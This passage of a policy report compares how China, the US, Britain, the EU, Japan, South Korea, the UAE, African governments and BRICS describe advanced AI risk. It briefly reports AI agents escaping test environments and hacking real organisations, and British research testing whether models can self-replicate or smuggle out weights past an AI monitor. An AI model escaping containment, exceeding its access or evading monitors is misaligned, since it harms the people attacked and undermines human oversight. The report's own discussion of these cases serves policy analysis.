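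Zeng is fairly relaxed about familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation, which he thinks developers can handle by repeatedly attacking a model, improving its defences and re-evaluating it. He doubts that current alignment methods, which rely on human feedback, would work on a superintelligence. He would rather "slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety than risk something irreversible. He also argues that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for all of humanity would require cooperation. He thinks the countries with the most advanced AI, including China, have the greatest duty to prevent reckless development.

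Zeng's remedy is less convincing than his warning. He hopes a superintelligence could develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own, instead of following values that people impose. He doesn't explain how developers would bring this about, or how they would tell real altruism from a good imitation. The warning doesn't depend on his claim about consciousness, because a system could have harmful aims without being conscious.

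Zeng has been blunter with foreign audiences. MIRI quotes him telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. The *People's Daily* interview shows that Chinese authorities let the case for slowing down appear prominently in the press, but it doesn't mean that slowing down is their policy.

Some Chinese experts have proposed ways to stop dangerous AI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. According to Concordia AI, he wants strict conditions to prevent abuse of this power, and accepts that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. In November 2025, a group of about 40 Chinese and foreign experts co-led by Zeng proposed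 international procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment when a catastrophe threatens. They published their report at the World Internet Conference, which China's cyberspace regulator organises, but the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

Zeng also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association with the policy scholar Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is a network of organisations with different specialities rather than a single public body.

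The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest technical capacity for testing. It trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a system that evaluates Chinese and foreign models on hundreds of benchmarks. An institute at Tsinghua University develops international standards for evaluation, and Zeng's institute in Beijing studies autonomous agents and catastrophic or existential risks.

In 2026 TC260's AI safety group held its first meeting, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists people from CAICT and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, among the deputy chairs. This membership shows how closely Chinese institutions connect technical safety with state security. At the meeting, Zhou called for preparation for frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results.

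Triolo points out that China has people who can look for signs of deception in a model, but apparently no independent body with the authority to make a company let them. The Shanghai laboratory isn't a neutral judge of its competitors, because it builds models, has government support and runs a business. There is also little public evidence that it can demand to test a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that regulators must act on its findings.

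### What Trump and Xi agreed

In November 2024, before Trump returned to office, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. By then, direct talks on AI safety had stopped after a single round in Geneva in May 2024. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue between their governments, which would end a two-year freeze.

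They met again in Washington from 23 to 25 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | Meeting | Form of the agreement | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | September | Written, in separate lists from each government | Who takes part and whether the talks must produce anything |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Written, in the same two lists | What counts as an incident and who answers |
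| Human involvement in military decisions | November | Spoken, by the US treasury secretary | Which decisions, and how much involvement |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | November | Spoken, by Trump | What they would be |

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The leaders also differed on competition, which Xi said should be about "catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser, according to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026).

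The written commitments were modest, but the two governments' accounts of them are unusually consistent. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026". In the White House fact sheet, as quoted by The Korea Times, this is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the next exchange is due "by November 2026". Both lists include an agreement to establish a channel for incidents. The commitments are otherwise the same, so neither government can easily deny having made them.

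However, an exchange of views doesn't oblige either side to change anything. The Korea Times took the November date as an apparent reference to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, a conversation between the presidents would have met the deadline, even if the people who test models never met.

The incident channel could be more useful. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack by the US government, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. Graylin reports that one session in Shanghai discussed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. That agreement worked even though both countries expected to remain adversaries. An AI version would need a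 shared list of incident types, a standard form for reporting them and thresholds for deciding which are urgent. The published sentences about the channel include none of these.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can test models, set thresholds and authorise a response. In China, many institutions share responsibility for AI safety. Senior officials in the United States change with each administration, so the people who learn how the channel works may soon leave.

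The November understanding is broader but much less firm. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

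These versions would permit different things. If people must take part in every military decision, an AI-controlled drone could not choose a target by itself. But a general could approve a major operation and leave thousands of later choices to machines if people only have to take part in launching it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

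China's published account was also more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's proposal concerns AI in general, and the quoted line does not mention military decisions. The Straits Times and TechRadar both base their reports of the military understanding on Bessent's interview, and neither cites a written text. Even if Bessent described the conversation accurately, a future government in either country could disregard his interview more easily than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both sides put in writing.

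Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He set the condition that regulation must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He still said that whoever wins the AI race wins. Bessent treated the race as separate from the military understanding. He called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

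Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The channel is only for their two governments. If an AI agent built in either country disrupted a bank in Lagos, the published wording would not require either government to tell Nigeria.

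## How do other rich economies describe it?

British ministers say openly that humans may lose control of AI, and European Union law requires developers of the most advanced models to assess that danger. Japan and South Korea also recognise serious risks, but their laws put at least as much emphasis on getting more AI built and used as on reducing those risks. The United Arab Emirates is helping to build some of the world's largest data centres, and its officials talk about who controls computing power and data. All five depend heavily on American and Chinese AI, as poorer countries do, but they have more ways to manage that dependence.

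### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department.

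The institute still works on the risk of AI escaping human control, though its new name could suggest otherwise. Kyle also wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The change removed some deployment risks, such as biased decisions, from the institute's work.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a team that studies whether models can get around the controls placed on them, and whether they tend to try. The team breaks an alarming ability, such as spreading across the internet unaided, into the skills it would require and tests models on each one, often using mock websites and networks. Its benchmark for self-replication has 50 tasks. Another evaluation checks whether an AI system can smuggle out a model's trained parameters while doing a legitimate job, without alerting a second AI monitoring for this. Such tests can't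 prove that a model is safe, but they show which obstacles to an escape are disappearing.

The AI Security Institute had its own containment failure in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in a routine cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute's security team noticed because unusual amounts of data were leaving the research systems. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, so the incident is poor evidence of how the same models treat ordinary users. It does suggest that even specialists in loss of control can misjudge what a test environment should allow.

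At the end of November the institute's directors sent the prime minister a warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The United Nations panel had reached a similar view in July, but this warning came from the heads of a government body that tests some models before release. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a tipping point, and he wants the G20 to sign an agreement on AI in 2027.

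Britain has so far done more to study the danger than to regulate it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recalled in his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 the government appointed four inspectors. Britain has roughly the opposite problem with AI, because its AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts but is a research organisation, and no law obliges developers to give it access.

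Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the plans announced with the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A few days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

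### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act calls the danger from the most advanced models "systemic risk". Under the legal definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

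A badly set up hospital chatbot in Lyon that recommends the wrong doses could be disastrous for patients, but it isn't a systemic risk. If a leading model has learned to hide its errors from the people checking it, and thousands of European companies use that model, the risk is probably systemic. Read literally, the definition would not cover harm the same model did in Kenya unless the European market was also harmed.

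The EU's AI Act classes a model among the most advanced if it was trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, but it can also cover a model with an equivalent impact, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The second criterion matters for efficient models such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which would fall below the threshold.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The chapter also lists abilities that could contribute to such risks, including evading human oversight, self-replication and automating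 AI research. It defines "insider threats" to include a company's own AI models as well as disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

A company that has signed the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Both periods begin only when the company learns that its model was involved. That could take days, as it did after July's break-in at Hugging Face.

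*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

The duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks after gaining these powers. The office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them on its AI safety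 team.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. It plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests. The legal case may be difficult because the Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests. The sources suggest the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk.

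The EU has delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use, such as screening job applicants. So the EU has postponed many of its rules on deployment risk while keeping its rules on model risk on schedule.

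### Japan and South Korea

Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law in May 2025. The law sets out basic policies and principles and imposes no fines, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. The government wanted to catch up in developing AI and address public concern about its risks.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, which the Cabinet Office published in July 2026, aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It divides the risks into technical ones, such as a chain of malfunctions that causes a large-scale failure; social ones, such as lost jobs and confusion over who is responsible for an agent's actions; and threats to national security, such as autonomous cyberattacks. The plan mentions "AI creating AI" as an example of technical progress. Burnham thinks much the same development is why the world is at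 a tipping point.

Japan has a shrinking population and too few workers, so the harm from adopting AI slowly is easier to see there than the harm from losing control of it. But the government has kept the option of becoming stricter. In the plan, it promises more technical staff for Japan's AI safety institute, evaluations of frontier models for threats to national security, and continuous review of the 2025 law as the risks change.

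South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines support for industry with duties on safety and transparency. Operators of the systems trained with the most computing power may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report the results to the science ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). The law also covers foreign systems that affect users or markets in South Korea.

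*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called the country's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. This is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties had begun more than five months earlier. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) describes the ministry's policy as "minimal enforcement", with a grace period of at least a year. Park (2026) puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

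| | European Union | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers extra safety duties | 10²⁵ operations, or less for a model with equivalent impact | 10²⁶ operations | No such threshold |
| Maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won | None |
| Position in December 2026 | Commission can investigate and fine | Fines suspended until at least January 2027 | Government relies on guidelines and voluntary action |

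A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have extra safety duties in the EU but not in South Korea. The fines differ even more. A developer with €10 billion in annual sales could be fined €300 million in the EU, while the maximum Korean fine would be negligible for a company of that size.

### Compute in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has tried to secure a place in AI by hosting data centres. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the website of the country's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster. The Emirati company G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and NVIDIA would supply the chips. The cluster will cost more than $30 billion, according to The National's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn* (2026). It is part of a planned campus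 five times as large.

The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told The National that his country wanted to give others "sovereign options", meaning AI that they could train and adapt themselves. In this view, dependence is the main danger and Emirati computing power is a remedy. Safety is one of eight AI principles that the government published in 2024, according to ocpl's *United Arab Emirates*. Abu Dhabi plans to have the world's first fully AI-powered government by 2027.

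The sovereignty on offer has limits. A foreign ministry that trained a model in Abu Dhabi might get better legal protection for its data, but it would still rely on American chips and, at Stargate, on American operators. The UAE itself needs Washington's permission to import the chips. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* explains that the Biden administration attached conditions to export licences, and that some experts in Washington saw access to the chips as a way to draw the UAE and other "swing states" away from Chinese technology.

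Having invested so much, the UAE has reason to be wary of a slowdown. A treaty that limited training would make its data centres less valuable, although people would still need computers to run existing models. Dario Amodei's proposal to keep Chinese companies out of foreign data centres would also restrict whom the UAE could serve. These incentives help explain why the UAE puts access to compute first, though they don't prove that Emirati officials dismiss loss of control.

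### Dependence, and the means to manage it

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says countries outside the United States and China face a difficult choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese models. Rich countries face this choice too. Narayan said in his October speech that much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy, public services and national security comes from abroad, and that a state without meaningful control over it cannot give its citizens control either. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.

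Even Britain's ability to test models depends on foreign companies. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By mid-October the institute again had early access to major American models, according to ITPro. A testing body with less expertise to offer in return might have found it harder to regain access.

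Japan's plan warns against "excessive dependence" on any one country or company. The government has given its employees an AI service, GENAI, that is meant to let them choose between models, so losing one supplier should not stop their work. Japan also wants to become an indispensable supplier of semiconductors, equipment and materials. A country that sells nothing the AI industry needs can still give its government employees a choice of models, but it cannot make itself indispensable in this way.

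Testing AI systems is much cheaper than building them. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American counterpart to Britain's institute has an annual budget of about $10 million, roughly an eighth of Britain's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The cost of Stargate UAE would fund the British institute for more than 370 years. Some larger middle-income countries could afford a serious testing body but not a frontier data centre, though they would still have to recruit scarce experts and persuade companies to cooperate.

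Market power is harder to acquire. Developers tolerate European rules because they want European customers, and even the EU has to consider the risk of American retaliation. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Togo would have far less bargaining power. If it adopted the AI Act word for word, an American developer could block Togolese users and lose almost nothing, whereas leaving the EU would cut the developer off from about 450 million people.

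## What do low- and middle-income countries say they want from AI?

Governments in low- and middle-income countries mostly say they want access to AI and the means to use it for development. When they mention risks, they talk more about disinformation, cybercrime, lost jobs and biased or foreign-made systems than about AI escaping its makers' control. South Africa's president is an exception. Most of the evidence comes from official documents and speeches, which may not match what governments spend money on or what their citizens think.

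### African strategies and speeches

The most systematic evidence covers only Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, studied 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also studied national AI strategies and policy frameworks, which they attribute to twelve countries in their introduction but to thirteen, plus the African Union, in their method section and results.

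They read every document in full and rated it by judgement, because they had too few texts for a reliable computer analysis. They rated a document "enthusiastic" if it presented AI as an opportunity, "instrumental" if it presented AI as a development tool that needs managing, and "cautious" if it called for restraint. They also rated how much each government emphasised development and safety, and sorted the governments by how they speak about AI. "Development champions" talk about growth and say little about risk, "governance advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine large ambitions with a serious discussion of risk.

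Every strategy scored "high" for its emphasis on development, and so did every government's speeches except Morocco's, which scored "medium". Nigeria links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. The safety ratings varied much more.

| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | How it speaks about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance advocate |
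| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
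| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development champion |

Morocco and Côte d'Ivoire are at opposite ends of the table. Morocco is cautious in its strategy and speeches, and has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country in the study. Côte d'Ivoire's strategy and speeches are enthusiastic and give little space to safety. This difference is a reason not to speak of a single "African position" on AI.

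Governments also tend to emphasise safety more in their strategies than in their speeches. Four of those in the table scored higher for safety in their strategies, and only South Africa scored higher in its speeches. Ethiopia has the widest gap. Its strategy scored medium-high, but its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Officials often write strategies for specialists and donors, while leaders may be addressing investors or voters, so the speeches could be a better guide to what a government cares about most.

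South Africa's rating for its strategy warrants particular caution. According to iAfrica's *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*, the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after readers found invented academic citations in it. In September the country still had no national AI policy.

Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" safety, which covers existing problems such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime, from "structural" safety. Structural risks include power concentrated in a few companies or states, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Nearly all the discussion of safety they found was about proximate risks, so a high safety score doesn't mean that a government is worried about superintelligence. Nigeria's strategy, for example, has a formal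 framework for assessing risk, and Kenya's covers job losses, "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms.

Part of the explanation is that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit into existing laws. They can also affect politicians personally, as when someone circulates a deepfake of a minister. A finance ministry would find it much harder to say what it should do next year about a misaligned system in California. Iluobe and Selvan accept that tight budgets also matter, but reject the idea that safety is simply a luxury for poor states.

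Their conclusion that existing policies seem to give structural risks "no attention at all" is stronger than their findings support. Morocco's government has warned about advanced AI, and Kenya's worries about platforms and data colonialism are partly worries about concentrated power and dependence. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that African governments had rarely discussed loss of control by mid-2026.

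Even this claim rests on a small sample of thirty-five statements from eleven sources. That is about three per source, so a single speech could change how a government is classified. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language barriers, and they don't report testing whether another reader would give the same ratings. They also included only statements that focused on AI. Since most African states have no AI strategy, the countries in the study are probably more engaged with the subject than their neighbours.

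### What governments put first

A UN consultation suggests similar priorities. In the six months before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers, civil society groups and others. Governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most other types ranked safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) by ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies.

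This result compares governments with other contributors, not poor countries with rich ones. The "governments" group includes both Germany's and Malawi's, while a safety researcher in Nairobi would be counted in a different group from Kenya's ministry. Most of the world's governments are in low- and middle-income countries, so their preferences may well explain the ranking, but the published summary does not break down the answers by country income.

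Even if each of the UN's 193 member states had sent one submission, they would have made up less than 13% of the total, so a simple count of all submissions would mostly reflect the priorities of others. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart capacity-building and safety were. A government could put capacity-building first and safety a close second, and the two overlap in practice. For example, a health ministry that trains people to test medical AI gains both the capacity to use it and some protection against its mistakes.

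### The BRICS declaration

BRICS is a diplomatic group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa that now has other members, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Iran. Its statements are only an approximate guide to what poorer countries want, because it also includes the United Arab Emirates, which is rich, and because China builds frontier models.

At their summit in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, BRICS leaders adopted a declaration that calls AI an "immense opportunity to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". In the passages quoted in Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), the leaders want wider access to AI resources, together with safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability. They also want to cooperate on building a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem".

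The dangers they name are mostly forms of misuse, such as cybercrime, hate speech, disinformation and deepfakes. The declaration also mentions "mitigating potential risks" without specifying them. The passages Mint quotes don't mention loss of control or a slowdown. SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026) reports that the leaders also call for common international rules on supply chain security.

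The leaders warn that AI may misappropriate or misrepresent knowledge, heritage and cultural values that are poorly represented in its training data, a concern that rarely appears in American arguments about superintelligence. They want people whose protected work is used for training to be paid fairly, in a way that respects the needs of developing countries. They also hope to use AI to manage electricity grids, prepare for health emergencies and improve education, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026).

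"Sovereign" could mean several things here. A country that replaced an American model with a Chinese one would be less dependent on the United States but no more self-reliant. A BRICS digital ecosystem might bring China more customers, while Ethiopia might hope for cheaper computing power and models that work in Amharic. Leaders who all call for sovereign AI may still disagree about who should own the data centres.

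In a joint statement, the national academies of science in BRICS countries say that a few countries and firms hold most AI capability, and that this is deepening the digital divide (BRICS Science Academies Forum, 2026). The academies want AI to help with climate change, public health, and shortages of food and water.

### India, Brazil and Indonesia

India set out its priorities when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, the use of AI in science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Safety would come mainly under trustworthy systems.

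The BRICS declaration has very similar wording on access to resources, energy efficiency, science, trustworthy AI, and growth and social good. India chaired BRICS in 2026, so it probably carried these ideas from one summit to the other. The two documents therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence of what developing countries want, but they show that other governments were willing to endorse India's priorities.

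Brazil stressed fairness when it chaired BRICS in 2025. That July, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance. According to D'Auria, writing on the website of Brazil's BRICS presidency, it asserts that every country, whatever its stage of development, has a right to benefit from, develop and use AI. The 2026 declaration commits BRICS members to carrying out this statement. Taken literally, a right to develop AI would conflict with any treaty that permanently confined advanced development to the countries already doing it.

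Indonesia has joined BRICS and so shares those commitments. Its economy produced about $1.4 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Five American technology companies expected to spend more than half that amount on capital investment in 2026. Even a large middle-income country would struggle to match that spending, so access to models built by others is a more realistic goal than building rival ones.

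Some developers in these countries are nevertheless trying to build their own models. The Indian company Sarvam AI has moved from modifying existing models to training new ones, partly to serve Indian languages better. So for India, "access" can mean computing power for its own developers as well as cheaper subscriptions to American chatbots.

### An African president on losing control

Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, was much more explicit about the dangers of advanced AI than the BRICS declaration when he spoke in New Delhi on 13 September, the day after the leaders adopted it. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him urging the other leaders to listen to the developers of the most powerful systems. He said these developers were warning about cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation, mass surveillance and job losses, and ultimately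 about "systems whose capabilities may become difficult for human beings to control".

Ramaphosa agreed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI companies should face outside checks, audits and government oversight. He pointed out that aviation, medicine, nuclear power and banking already work this way. He proposed an international body to evaluate AI, and called for companies to report serious incidents and for safeguards to become stronger as models become more capable. He also wanted investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing countries.

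His speech shows that a leader can take loss of control seriously and still want more AI at home. In July he had told a Google Cloud event in Johannesburg that countries that hesitated over AI would be left behind. iAfrica sees the September speech as a change of emphasis. The different audiences may explain some of the change, since Google sells AI services and the BRICS leaders were discussing international rules.

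Ramaphosa also endorsed Xi Jinping's proposal for a BRICS AI ecosystem, according to ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach*. He therefore partly agrees with both Xi and Amodei, who wants to keep advanced chips away from China. South Africa has little reason to choose between them, because it would benefit both from American companies having to submit to audits and from having more suppliers.

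The speech shows that American developers' warnings have reached at least one African government, but it adds no evidence that the warnings are right, and it doesn't show that other African governments agree. Iluobe and Selvan's study could not have included the speech, which came two months after it was published, but one more statement would not have changed the overall pattern.

### The benefits they hope for

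A World Bank report gives the most detailed explanation of why AI appeals to poorer countries. It advises governments rather than recording what they want, although ministers from Morocco and Nigeria and a senior Indian official sat on its advisory panel, along with a Google executive. Its academic advisers included Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology, and Zeng Yi, who wants to go slowly with superintelligence.

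The main argument is that many countries have too few doctors, teachers, agricultural experts and skilled officials, and that training more takes decades. AI could let less specialised workers do some of the same tasks. For example, a nurse could photograph a patient's eyes and use software to decide whether the patient needs to see a specialist. In Bangladesh, AI increased the number of patients clinics could screen each day for diabetic eye disease by 40%.

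Other examples have little to do with the most advanced models:

- In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each.
- In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped small farmers decide how much to plant and spend. Some saved as much as $560.
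- Kenya's courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which has helped to reduce a large backlog.

The World Bank calls many such tools "small AI". The model may be small enough to run offline on a phone, or it may do only one job, such as recognising a diseased leaf. Some small AI relies on a large model in a data centre, which people reach by phone call or text message. Even then, users need useful answers about crops or fractions, which don't require a machine that outperforms people at everything.

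The Bank advises countries to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions, and try to build frontier models only later, if at all. It expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits. A medical AI used in Nigeria, trained on data from rich countries, recommended far too many laboratory tests. A tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

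Poorer countries also have a smaller share of jobs that AI could take over, because more of their people work on farms or in other manual jobs. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. Generative AI could make 16.2% of jobs in poorer countries significantly more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich ones.

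The report's foreword gives different figures for automation, with less than a tenth of jobs at risk in developing economies and more than a third in rich ones. The foreword refers to AI in general, which may explain some of the difference, but "more than a third" is far above 14.2%. Both sets of figures support the claim that rich countries are more exposed, but neither is precise enough for a labour minister to estimate how many people will need new work.

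Lower exposure also limits the benefits of AI. At current levels of exposure and use, the Bank expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The gap across whole populations is wider, because a smaller share of people in poorer countries are online.

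The evidence for large benefits remains thin. The Bank acknowledges that it is hard to find definitive proof that AI is speeding up growth, creating better jobs or improving public services at scale. Only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. More than half of the government agencies the Bank surveyed in low- and lower-middle-income countries have no system for evaluating how well their AI performs. Rori's results are encouraging, but a national programme may not work as well as a successful project with committed staff.

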